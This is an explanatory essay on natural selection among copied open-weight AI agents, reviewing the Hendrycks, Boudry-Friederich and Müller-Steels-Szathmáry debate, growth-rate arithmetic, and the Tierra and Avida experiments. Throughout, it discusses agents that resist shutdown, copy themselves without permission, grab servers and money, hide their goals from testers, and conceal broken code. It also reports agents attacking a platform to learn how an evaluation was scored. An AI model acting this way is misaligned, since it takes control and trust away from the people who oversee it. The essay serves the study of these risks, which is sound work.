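# Natural selection among freely copied and modified AI agents

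## What selection among copies of AI agents would require

Natural selection could arise among AI agents wherever many copies of an AI system run at once, the copies differ, and some versions leave more copies than others. The versions that multiply faster then make up a growing share of the total, whether or not anyone wants them to. This process doesn't require genes or cells. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that it would shape AI, and that the most successful agents would tend to seek power, deceive people and protect themselves from shutdown. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels have since defended a version of this claim, and the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich have disputed it.

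### Copies that nobody can recall

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can restrict or withdraw the model at any time. According to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, an open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run, change and pass on, and that nobody can take back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability.

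A model by itself only turns input into output. An agent is a model that runs in a loop so that it can act over many steps. The code, instructions, memory files and tools that make this possible are called the scaffold. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, which changes its weights and behavior.

Suppose a company publishes a model's weights. One person runs the model at home as an agent that sorts email. A software firm fine-tunes it on its own code and runs two hundred copies on rented servers. Someone else rewrites the instructions, adds a tool for opening cloud accounts and posts the result online. Soon there are thousands of copies running in dozens of versions, on machines whose owners don't know one another. The company can't switch them off. Each owner can stop some copies and a cloud provider can close some accounts, but no single person or authority can stop them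 all, which makes them an unhalted population.

A lineage is a model or agent together with the copies and modified copies that descend from it. In *Evolutionary AI Control*, Cadotte (2026) gives the example of a coding agent allowed to copy itself so that it can work on a large task in parallel. Each copy starts with its parent's instructions and working notes, and can revise them before making copies of its own.

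### Lewontin's three conditions

*The Units of Selection*, by the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970), gives the usual test for whether natural selection applies to something. It reduces Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population must differ (variation), different kinds of individual must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness), and parents and offspring must resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population evolves.

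Lewontin deliberately stated the conditions without requiring scarcity or a particular mechanism of inheritance. Two strains of bacteria growing in more broth than they can use are undergoing natural selection if one divides faster than the other. So selection among copies of an agent wouldn't require them to compete for machines or even interact.

In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith corrected the standard wordings of these conditions. He found that offspring only have to resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen individuals, and that variation can be deliberate instead of random. He also showed why the definition of fitness must include time as well as the number of offspring. Suppose type A splits in two every day and type B every two days. Every individual of either type leaves exactly two offspring, but A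 grows by a factor of 2 per day and B by only about 1.41.

Of the conditions for natural selection, heredity is the easiest for AI agents to meet, because a copied file is identical to the original. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list what an agent could pass on: instructions, memories, adapters (small sets of extra weights that people train and attach to a model), tools, code and policies. The model's own weights belong on the list too. Memory files make the inheritance partly Lamarckian, meaning that a copy can receive what its parent learned during use, which animals mostly can't pass on through their genes.

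Living things get much of their variation from copying errors, but a faithfully copied file has none, so variation among agents has to come from other sources. People fine-tune weights, merge two models or write new instructions. Agents edit their own tools and accumulate different memories depending on the work they do. These changes produce plenty of variation, most of it deliberate.

Differential fitness is harder to establish because inspecting a file does not reveal it. Fitness here means the expected number of working copies a variant leaves, counting only those that can copy themselves or be copied by someone else. A fine-tuned model that writes better poetry but runs on no more machines is no fitter. Cadotte requires evidence of autonomous Darwinian evolution in a deployed population to show that inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. Hendrycks accepts imitation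 or reused training data as heredity, which makes the conditions easier to meet but also makes "descendant" a vaguer term and descendants harder to count.

### The argument in premises

Applied to an unhalted population, the argument runs like this:

1. Many copies of open-weight agents run at once, and nobody can stop them all. (Empirical.)
2. The copies differ, and they pass many of their differences on to their own copies. (Empirical.)
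3. Some inherited differences change how many working copies a variant leaves in a given time. (Empirical.)
4. Variants that leave more working copies in a given time come to make up a larger share of the population. (Mathematical.)
5. Copies need computing power, money and access to machines, and people sometimes shut copies down, so copies that acquire more resources and resist interference leave more working copies. (Empirical.)
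6. People's choices about what to copy and what to delete do not outweigh that advantage. (Empirical.)
7. Therefore selection favors copies that acquire resources and resist interference, whatever their makers intended.

Almost all of the argument's claims are about machines, markets and people, and could turn out false. It is hard to doubt that copies vary and inherit their differences. The argument depends mainly on the claims that grabbing resources and avoiding shutdown help agents get copied, and that human choices don't cancel this advantage.

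Three questions are easily confused: whether selection occurs, how strong it is, and what it favors. The conditions for selection to occur are easy to meet. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that modern AI systems already meet them, since people copy models, the models vary, and some variants perform in ways that get them reused. Web browsers and recipes also meet these conditions. Meeting them does not establish whether the effect takes a month or a century, or whether it produces anything worth worrying about.

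### How fast one variant replaces another

The strength of selection has a simple measure. Suppose variants A and B both grow exponentially and don't affect each other. After time t, the number of A copies is A(0) × exp(r_A t), where r_A is A's growth rate, and likewise for B. Divide one by the other:

A(t) / B(t) = A(0) / B(0) × exp(st), where s = r_A − r_B.

The ratio on the left is the odds of A against B, and s is A's growth advantage. *Spatial competition constrains resistance to targeted cancer therapy* uses the same derivation to predict which of two cell lines will crowd out the other.

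Suppose A doubles every 4 days and B every 5. A growth rate is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by the doubling time, so A grows at 0.173 per day and B at 0.139. A's growth advantage s is therefore about 0.035 per day. If A starts as 1 copy in 10,000, its odds are 1 to 9,999, and it reaches half the population when exp(st) equals 9,999, after about 266 days.

For the first 133 of those days, A makes up less than 1 percent of the population, so someone sampling a few dozen copies would probably miss it. A variant that starts a hundred times rarer, at one in a million, needs only about 133 more days to reach the same share.

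The advantage has to be measured as the difference between growth rates, not their ratio. *On measuring selection in experimental evolution* (Chevin, 2010) makes this point in criticizing biologists' habit of using the ratio. In the example, A grows 25 percent faster than B. If the doubling times were 40 and 50 days, A would still grow 25 percent faster, but the takeover would last more than seven years.

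In late 2021 the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus displaced Delta. *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* reports that the ratio of Omicron to Delta grew 8.1-fold each week in the United Kingdom and 10.2-fold in Denmark. The British figure corresponds to an s of about 0.30 per day, which is enough for a variant to go from 1 in 10,000 infections to half of them in a month. By comparison, the ratio in the example with agents grows by a factor of less than 1.3 a week.

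The formula also implies that people trying to contain such a population would not delay A's takeover by shutting down copies of both variants at the same rate. Suppose that rate is 0.15 per day, or roughly one running copy in seven each day. A still grows by about 2 percent a day, while B shrinks by about 1 percent. Their growth rates still differ by 0.035, because the removal rate cancels when one is subtracted from the other. If the population starts at a million copies, 100 of them A, about 49,000 of each variant remain after 266 days. The population has fallen by nine-tenths, but A makes up half of it on the same day as it would have without the shutdowns.

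### What the formula leaves out

Every new variant starts rare, so it can die out by chance. If each copy divides at rate g and disappears at a lower rate d, a lineage that begins with N copies dies out with probability (d/g) to the power N, a standard result that *Cell Population Growth Kinetics in the Presence of Stochastic Heterogeneity* applies to cells. For variant A under the shutdowns just described, a single copy has about an 87 percent chance of leaving no surviving line. The risk falls to 24 percent for ten copies and to less than one in a million for a hundred. In a large population of constant size, small improvements are less likely to survive. Haldane's formula, which *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* examines, gives a lone variant with a small advantage s per generation a survival probability of about 2s in the textbook case, so a variant with a 1 percent advantage dies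 out about 98 times in 100. Unlike bacteria, AI agents can get around this stage if people launch a new variant on a thousand machines at once.

Selection also depends on the supply of new variants. The formula describes competition between two existing versions, not how often a better one appears. *Evolution in the weak-mutation limit* shows mathematically that when useful changes are rare, a population spends most of its time waiting for one. A helpful variant, once it appears, either vanishes quickly or takes over in a time of the order of ln N / s for a population of size N. AI agents might wait less, because people and agents can look for improvements deliberately, and because one lineage can take code from another. Open Forum compares this to bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. Selection would explain less of the outcome in these cases, since if an engineer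 designs the winning feature, its success is mostly due to the engineer.

The number of hosts, or machines that can run a copy, is also limited. In the example without shutdowns, 100 copies doubling every 4 days would number about 10 sextillion (10^22) by day 266, so growth would have to stop long before then. In one of Chevin's models, two types share the same maximum population and s falls toward zero as they approach it, so the faster type's advantage fades before it has finished taking over. Selection can still continue after the machines are full if copies keep shutting down and freeing their machines, because variants can differ in how quickly they fill the vacancies.

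Finally, variants may interact. One might attack another, or do work that the other depends on, and s then changes with the mix of variants. Cadotte constructs a case in which two lineages that would each die out alone grow exponentially together.

### What selection would favor

This arithmetic does not depend on whether a variant seeks power. A variant that spreads by stealing computing time has the same s as one that spreads equally fast by being pleasant to work with.

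An experiment that Lewontin describes shows that a mutant's advantage can depend on its environment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues let RNA molecules copy themselves in a test tube and found a mutant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the mutant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1, so a mutant starting at 1 in 10,000 would reach half the population in under an hour. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

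Selection would likewise favor resistance to shutdown only where someone is shutting copies down, and would favor it more the harder they try. In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's announcement of their work, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warn that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for escape from that control. But an agent that resists its owner may lose the owner's payments for its server. Whether resistance still helps it spread depends on how easily it can find another machine and another source of money.

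Being useful can also get an agent copied. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits likely to spread, along with merely appearing useful, which would spread for the same reason wherever users can't tell the difference. He expects less constrained agents to win eventually because they have more options, such as breaking a law when nobody will notice. Boudry replies, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that selection alone doesn't imply selfish or dangerous AI, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

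*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes a breeder scenario from an ecosystem scenario. In the breeder scenario, people set the criteria and decide which systems reproduce, as farmers do with cattle. In the ecosystem scenario, copies spread without such decisions, and whatever spreads best prevails.

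## The dispute over whether AI evolves like wild or domesticated animals

Dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but people chose which dogs bred, and dogs became much friendlier. The published dispute about AI evolution is mostly about whether a large population of AI agents would resemble dogs or wolves. It began with Hendrycks, who expects competition to leave people little real choice about which agents spread.

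### Why Hendrycks expects selfish agents

Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. Selfishness here means spreading one's own information, often at the expense of others, with or without intent. A lion that kills a rival's cubs is selfish in this sense, and an AI that takes over someone's job often is too. The definition is therefore broad enough to include much of what customers willingly pay for.

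In Hendrycks's account, competition gradually reduces human control. At first, a company checks everything its AI produces. After months or years without mistakes, the checks look like a waste of money, so the company drops them, and later it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose business to those that do. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, perhaps going through several generations in minutes, and people's original goals have less and less influence.

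Hendrycks argues that control is already slipping by comparing today's models with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Modern models learn from data, and their developers can't fully explain what the models have learned. Developers gave up transparency, a safety property, in exchange for performance. But the argument needs evidence that AI is becoming more selfish, and a loss of transparency doesn't show that.

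Hendrycks says that selection will be intense if AIs adapt rapidly, if many different ones exist, or if companies or nations compete hard. Open weights add variety and make models easy to adapt, but they do less to increase competition. The competition Hendrycks has in mind is mostly among companies and militaries, and someone who runs a copy at home to sort email has no rival.

### Why evolved cooperation might not protect people

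Natural selection also produced kindness in some animals, such as vampire bats that feed regurgitated blood to hungry neighbors. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms biologists use to explain such behavior and concludes that they would mostly lead AIs to be kind to other AIs.

Reciprocity means helping now in return for help, or a better reputation, later. It works only while the other party has something to offer. People seldom trade favors with ravens, and AIs far more capable than people might likewise gain little from trading favors with people. At present, though, reciprocity gives people a strong position, because an open-weight agent needs a server, electricity and money, and ultimately depends on people for all of them.

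Kin selection explains help between relatives. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favors helping when r × b > c, where r is the relatedness between the two individuals, b is the benefit to the recipient and c is the cost to the helper. (Hendrycks states the inequality backwards, but his conclusion about humans is still correct.) People and AIs share no ancestry, so r is about zero and kin selection does not favor AIs that help people. In a population of many different models, two copies of the same file have an r close to 1, so selection would favor help between them whenever b exceeds c.

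Groups of cooperators can also outcompete groups of cheats. But a mixed group of AIs and people would lose to a group of AIs alone once the people stopped contributing, and animals that cooperate within a group, such as chimpanzees, can be vicious to outsiders. Smarter AIs might also reason their way to better morals, but Hendrycks argues that this would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs that know them also act on them.

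### Cowen's request for a model

In an April 2023 Marginal Revolution post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks argued in words and offered no formal model, although evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. By Cowen's account, Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 percent. Cowen wanted any model to include two simple ideas. The first is that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and not everyone wants a ruthless assistant. The second is that people can give AIs incentives, as employers do with workers, and stop investing in those that shirk.

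A crude model of the first idea is easy to write down. Suppose variant D is docile and variant G grabs resources. People launch new copies of D at a rate h_D per running copy per day and delete running copies at a rate m_D. The same rates for G are h_G and m_G. G also copies itself without permission, at a rate a. Its growth advantage over D is then

s = a − (h_D − h_G) − (m_G − m_D).

Suppose people launch D at a rate of 0.20 per day and G at 0.12, and delete D at 0.05 and G at 0.15. These preferences lower G's growth rate by 0.18 per day relative to D's, so G gains on D only if a is greater than 0.18. Unauthorized copying alone would have to be fast enough to double G's numbers in under four days.

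These numbers are invented, but the formula helps show where the two sides disagree. Hendrycks in effect expects the two differences in brackets to shrink or change sign, because companies under pressure prefer whatever wins and because an AI built into daily operations is hard to delete. His critics reply that people still choose which AIs to copy, which amounts to saying that *a* is zero.

### Domestication as the better comparison

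Two years after Hendrycks's paper, Boudry and Friederich argued in *The Selfish Machine?* that he conflates two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's conditions to show that AI will undergo selection, but those conditions don't specify who or what selects. The link to selfishness comes from blind selection, in which nobody chooses. Dogs meet the same conditions, but people bred many of them for meekness by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing.

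Boudry and Friederich describe the difference using the idea of a Darwinian space, from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Every evolving population has a position in this abstract space, whose dimensions include how accurately individuals reproduce, whether small changes tend to have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Populations with many small, heritable variations and accurate copying are the clearest cases of Darwinian evolution. Slime molds and empires are marginal cases, as are most computer viruses, which copy themselves well but have no source of variation.

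Boudry and Friederich expect AI to differ from the clear cases too. Developers borrow ideas across lineages, make large changes all at once and, most importantly, have foresight. In blind evolution, a bad variant has to exist and fail before selection can remove it, whereas an engineer who understands aerodynamics can reject a bad wing design before it is built. The more such understanding shapes the result, the less of it is explained by selection among finished designs, and the less useful wild animals are as a guide.

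This is a good reason to distrust easy analogies with wolves, but not a reason to expect slow change, since borrowing and large jumps can both speed up evolution. Boudry and Friederich also don't claim that domesticated AI is safe; an army that selects AIs for lethality would still be domesticating them.

Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this standard, because most choose their own mates. They argue that AI counts as domesticated because GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. In the formula above, complete domestication means a is zero.

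Freely run open-weight copies pass the test as long as a person decides to launch each one. But no one controls the whole population, because owners can't stop each other from copying a variant, and any owner can give an agent the tools and permission to copy itself. If one did, people would have given up control of reproduction in that lineage, even if every other owner still controlled how their own agents were copied.

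Hendrycks had partly anticipated the objection in an appendix, where he argues that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so calling the process artificial selection changes little. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation and nuclear power became safer despite competition. Passengers care about safety, regulators set standards, and a safety failure can put an airline out of business. The costs of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They grant that AI has many more uses than a reactor, and so more ways to go wrong, and that engineers understand it less well.

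The comparison with aviation fits companies that sell access to closed models better than it fits people who run open-weight models. Someone running a modified model at home has no customers to lose, and a regulator may not know that the copy exists. That person has reason to avoid an agent that wastes their money or deletes their files, but avoiding such agents does much less to protect other people.

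Boudry and Friederich concede that if AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, selfish and dangerous ones could well evolve and would resist being switched off. They add that even then the process might not stay blind, because sufficiently capable AIs could plan their own successors. That possibility makes the outcome harder to predict from biology, but not obviously safer for people.

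### What training selects

The engineer Eric Drexler reached similar conclusions independently. *The Resource Frame*, which he published on AI Prospects and revised in January 2026, starts from the fact that every animal descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce. Self-preservation is therefore basic to how animals work. Machine learning instead selects parameters, architectures, training procedures and data by how well they perform on tasks, so useful features can continue even if no whole system is preserved.

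Training also makes use of failures that evolution would discard. An animal that dies young contributes nothing further, but in gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, even a useless intermediate version provides information about how to adjust them next. And a single AI product may call on dozens of models for brief tasks, so there is no obvious individual whose survival could matter.

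Drexler allows that models can still imitate people who want to live and gain power, because they learn from text by and about such people, and that some kinds of training or design can produce self-preserving behavior. But he worries more about systems that are very good at pleasing people in harmful ways, as some social media feeds already are.

All this describes a model before its release. Once thousands of people run the weights as agents, whole working copies persist or disappear, along with their instructions and memories. Selection among them would act on much the same kind of unit as selection among animals. Drexler's argument still suggests that such a population would start out without an animal's deep drive to survive.

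The starting point could matter for a long time. A reader commenting on a later essay by Boudry pointed out that AI can be feral but never wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because of what breeders selected long ago. Open-weight agents would inherit trained docility in the same way, though a model's owner can deliberately train it away much faster than anyone could breed it out of dogs.

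### Many breeders

The debate moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI*. They agreed that breeding differs from uncontrolled evolution, but thought the comparison with domestic animals too reassuring. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry quotes one of their objections, that he and Friederich assume centralized control. When anyone can copy and modify open weights and agent templates, many users, hobbyists and competitors shape what spreads. To the three authors, this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

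They add that selection happens at several stages. A company may select a model for docility, and then online platforms select for engagement or for evading filters, while attackers select for skill at breaking into systems. Selfish traits that the company removed could return.

Boudry answered in that essay, in Quillette and then in a short PNAS commentary in July. He argues that selection by many separate people is still breeding. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners produced domesticated crops and dogs with no central plan, often without thinking about it. He says varied preferences, which produced many kinds of dog, also make it less likely that one selfish type will take over. And when an attacker breeds a harmful agent, he argues, the harm comes from the attacker's intentions, just as the harm from an addictive cigarette comes from the tobacco company's intentions.

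Boudry is right that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind, but his point about varied preferences is weaker. Owners want different things from their agents, but all the copies need machines to run on, and all of them can be deleted. A trait that helps an agent get machines or avoid deletion could spread among email sorters and trading bots alike. Hendrycks uses the term "fitness convergence" for the idea that different AIs would come to share traits that help them spread. Some of these traits would help even if people did all the copying. For example, a company is less likely to switch off an agent that is closely tied to its operations than one that is easy to remove.

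Shared human preferences have the opposite effect. Dog breeds differ in size and shape, but nearly all owners wanted an animal that wouldn't bite them, and nearly all owners of AI agents presumably want obedience. Even with many breeders, the trait that becomes common depends on whether owners' preference for obedient agents outweighs whatever advantage agents get from being hard to remove.

Many breeders also raise the chance that one gives up control. Suppose 10,000 people run agents independently, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting a self-copying agent loose, through carelessness or malice. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 63 percent. A single breeder with the same yearly risk would take about 10,000 years to reach that chance.

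Boudry doesn't really dispute this. He thinks it plausible that some AIs will eventually go feral, by accident or by design, and that they would be hard to eradicate. He expects a long arms race like the one against computer viruses, with well-behaved AIs hunting the feral ones, and notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. That is a reason to doubt that feral AI would end the world, but it could still do a great deal of damage. In its statement on the PNAS paper, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research mentions the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence, and warns that efficient replicators would sooner or later divert resources that people need.

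### Breeding for intelligence

By Boudry's account, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry mainly object that AI is bred for different traits than farm animals were. Breeders selected animals for traits such as fur color or milk taste, which did not weaken human control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because humans are more intelligent. Each successful generation of AI would therefore make the next one harder to control.

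Boudry replies that being more capable doesn't make an AI want to dominate. Chess programs have been far better than any grandmaster for years and are no harder to control than before. He thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come from deliberate programming or thousands of generations of blind selection.

The chess example is weaker than it looks, because a chess program can only choose moves. A coding agent writes programs, handles passwords and sets up servers, and it would need the same skills to copy itself. Making such agents more capable raises the highest value that *a* could reach, but this doesn't mean that any of them would copy themselves unasked. An agent with open weights doesn't need to be inclined to copy itself, because its owner can instruct it to spread.

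The two sides also disagree about how close the danger is. The PNAS paper describes some current research, such as a self-improving coding system called the Darwin Gödel Machine, as edging toward the ecosystem scenario. Boudry objects that people still choose the tests that determine which of its agents reproduce. The paper also raises the question of whether the world is approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry answers that the COVID-19 virus came from a lineage with hundreds of millions of years of wild selection behind it, which AI lacks. He is right about the history, but human engineering has already given AI models abilities that they didn't have to evolve in the wild, so the lack of such a history is only partly comforting.

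### Failures that tests miss

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry*, published in PNAS in July, that even careful breeding can go wrong, because breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behavior. They call this "phenotypic" evaluation, after the biologists' word for an organism's visible traits. Such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures, and the problem gets worse if more useful systems are also harder to control.

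If a developer tests a variant 10,000 times and sees no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, at the 95 percent confidence level. Owners who then ran the variant on a million tasks a day could see up to 300 serious failures daily. The developer could withdraw a closed model after the first few failures, but if the weights were open, each owner would have to find out about the problem and decide to act.

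A rare failure doesn't by itself start an evolutionary process. Suppose an agent occasionally copies itself to another machine by mistake. The new copy has the same weights, so it is just as unlikely to copy itself again, and the lineage gains very little. The behavior would become more common among its descendants if the copy also inherited whatever triggered it, such as a note in its memory file. Tests of the original weights alone wouldn't detect this increase.

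Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that breeders always worked this way, choosing dogs for thousands of years by looks and behavior without understanding the genetics. That is true, but the method sometimes had harmful results. His paper with Friederich mentions potato varieties that became poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. Farmers could stop planting such a variety, and potatoes take a season to multiply.

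The two sides disagree about deception in a similar way. Müller and colleagues say that deceptive AI could gain leverage over people, use it to extend its abilities, and in time copy itself with heritable variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems have already replicated themselves. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive. A moth whose wings fool predators leaves more offspring, so the genes behind those wings spread. A language model learned to produce deceptive text from human writing, and in his view its future does not depend on whether the deception succeeds.

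Open-weight models can provide the kind of feedback Boudry finds missing. If one fine-tuned version of a coding model admits when its code doesn't work and another hides it, users who can't easily tell that the code is broken may rate the second more highly and download it more often. Concealment would then spread through copying. This would still be domesticated evolution by Boudry's definition, since people choose what to download, but they would be choosing badly. He also argued in his earlier essay that AI companies respond to deception by retraining their models. Companies can do that for the next release, but not for the copies other people already have.

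The remaining dispute is about how cautious governments should be. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, arguing that governments shouldn't wait for certainty when the possible damage includes the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution also causes harm, as when fear of nuclear power led to many deaths from fossil fuel pollution. He nevertheless supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so the two sides agree on the policy that matters most for feral AI.

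Neither side says exactly where breeding would end and an ecosystem begin. Rana and Singh, writing in PNAS a week after the reply, propose checking a system for autonomous replication, inherited components, ways of producing variation, selection pressures, and access to the outside world through tools such as browsers or cloud services. An open-weight agent that people modify, share and connect to the internet can easily have all of these except autonomous replication. Under this checklist, the boundary therefore depends mainly on whether agents can copy themselves without help and whether anything stops them.

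### Resource-seeking without selection

An agent might gather resources and resist shutdown without any evolution among copies. If told to keep a website online for a year, an agent that plans well may work out that it can't do this once it has been switched off, and that extra money, a second server and a backup copy of itself would help. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described such drives in 2008. Boudry and Friederich quote his prediction that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless their makers explicitly build them otherwise. This idea is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means.

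Drexler accepts the reasoning but stresses that it applies only to a system that pursues a final goal. A model that answers a question and stops has no use for a second server. Boudry goes further and says that language models do nothing until somebody asks them to. But people build agents so that a model keeps working toward a goal after the first request, sometimes for a long time. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently in large part to learn how an evaluation was scored.

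This second route weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies. They consider an AI that understands how people are selecting and hides its selfishness to pass. They call this scenario close to circular, because the AI would already have to be selfish to have a motive to hide anything. But an agent with an ordinary task could also have such a motive. If its testers would replace its goal with one that leaves the task undone, hiding the goal helps the agent complete the task.

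The two explanations predict different things. Instrumental behavior depends on an agent's goal and its ability to plan, and can appear in a single copy on its first day. Selection requires a population and time, and can spread a trait that serves nobody's goal. *Instrumental succession*, a paper from August 2026, draws a related contrast between humans, whose intermediate goals evolved to serve reproduction, and AIs, which were engineered.

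An agent with a task to finish may have reason to keep its resources and stay switched on, but selection might instead favor one that hands its resources to new copies, or even sacrifices itself so that many relatives survive. Hendrycks makes this point himself, and warns that hoarding power can lower an agent's fitness.

Someone with good records of which copies descended from which could tell whether a behavior comes from training or instructions, or has spread by selection. If a newly released model already takes over spare servers, its training or instructions explain the behavior, and the remedy is better goals and constraints. If the behavior starts out rare and becomes common because the copies that have it leave more copies, selection explains the increase, and the remedy is control over copying.

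Both could also operate in the same population. An agent might work out that a second server would help with its task and write the method into its memory file. If the agent or its owner then copied the file, the method would become a heritable trait that selection could act on.

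## Tierra and Avida: evolution among simple programs

Researchers who study small self-copying programs can keep full records of which copy descended from which, because the whole population sits inside one computer. Nobody can do this for AI agents copied across thousands of private machines. The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early system, Tierra. In *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), he started with a single program that could only copy itself and left it running in a block of computer memory.

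### How Tierra works

The memory held 60,000 instructions, and Ray's first program, the ancestor, took up 80 of them. To copy itself, the ancestor searched for the marker patterns at its own beginning and end and subtracted one address from the other to get its length. It reserved a free stretch of memory that long and copied itself there, one instruction at a time. Then it divided, and the copy got its own simulated processor and began copying itself in the same way. The first copy took the ancestor 839 steps.

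A scheduler gave each program a short turn on the real processor. A program could write only to its own memory and the memory it had reserved for its offspring, but it could read and run its neighbors' code.

Variation came from errors that Ray built into the system. It flipped one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions that programs copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 30 copies of the ancestor had a copying error. It also occasionally flipped a bit elsewhere in memory or executed an instruction incorrectly.

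Once programs filled about 80 percent of the memory, a routine called the reaper began deleting them to make room. New programs joined the bottom of a queue and the reaper deleted from the top, so programs died as they aged. Those that kept producing errors moved up the queue and died sooner. Ray set no goal and did not choose which programs survived, which makes Tierra a very small version of the ecosystem scenario.

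### What evolved in Tierra

Some programs got shorter. Ray, in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, reported self-copying programs of 22 instructions, which needed 146 steps to copy themselves instead of 839. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions, however long he let the runs continue. Programs shrank faster as the mutation rate rose, up to about one new mutation for every four programs per generation. At twice that rate, whole populations often died out.

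The shrinking depended on how the scheduler divided computing time. If every program gets an equal turn, a short one finishes copying itself sooner. When Ray allocated time in proportion to length, this advantage disappeared, and populations stayed near the ancestor's length for a long while before jumping to between 400 and 800 instructions. When he favored long programs, one run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions. These results are good evidence for Boudry's view that the outcome depends on the selection pressures. Whoever allocates computing time therefore also has a lot of influence over what evolves.

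A single flipped bit in the ancestor could produce a parasite. The flip changes the marker for the copying routine into the marker for the program's end, so the program calculates its length as 45 instructions and produces offspring without the copying routine. This offspring, the parasite, can't copy itself alone. But when it calls for the missing routine, the search continues into nearby memory and finds the routine in an intact neighbor, where the parasite can run it. The parasite copies faster than its host because it is little more than half as long. Parasites usually appeared within a few million instructions, which took less than an hour on Ray's laptop.

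The 45-instruction parasites couldn't invade the 79-instruction hosts that evolved next, but a 51-instruction parasite then evolved that could live off them. Some 80-instruction programs captured the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Programs of 61 instructions then evolved that could copy themselves only beside others like them. Finally, 27-instruction cheats evolved that sat between two cooperating neighbors and took over the processor as it passed from one to the other.

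None of these programs had goals or could plan, so Tierra supports Hendrycks's claim that blind selection can produce selfish behavior without intent, though it doesn't show that it always does. Parasitism was possible in Tierra because Ray let programs run each other's code. In *Tapes Together Strong* (2026), self-copying programs had to solve tasks together to get energy, and they converged on strategies that didn't destroy their partners.

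### A complex function in Avida

In an interview for *Digital Evolution*, the physicist Christoph Adami called Tierra a proof of concept. He built Avida because he wanted a system for controlled experiments like those biologists run on bacteria. Programs in Avida can get extra processor time by doing useful calculations, which helps them multiply.

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used Avida to test whether random changes and selection could produce a complicated ability. Each population started as 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions. Fifteen did the copying and the other 35 did nothing. Each new copy replaced a program, usually a neighbor, which kept the population at 3,600. Programs got more computing time for performing any of nine logic functions, from twice as much for the easiest to 32 times as much for the hardest, called EQU.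 EQU compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The shortest program the researchers could write for it had 19 instructions.

EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The runs lasted 15,873 generations, each defined as the time the ancestor took to copy itself. In the population that Lenski and colleagues examined most closely, EQU appeared after roughly 4,400 generations, in a program of 60 instructions. Removing any one of 35 of those instructions destroyed the function. The mutation just before the one that produced EQU had cut the program's fitness by more than half, yet EQU didn't work without it.

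The researchers then stopped rewarding some of the simpler functions. With one or two of them unrewarded, 124 of 360 populations still evolved EQU, not clearly a smaller share than before. With only EQU rewarded, none of 50 did, even though these populations produced more variants on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). No particular simpler function was essential, but EQU evolved only when some of them were rewarded.

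An agent that spreads by itself would also need several abilities at once, such as getting into a machine, moving a large file there, starting it up and paying the bills. Random variation would hardly ever produce the whole set if these abilities were useful only together. But people already want agents to set up servers, move files and make payments, so most of the abilities are rewarded separately.

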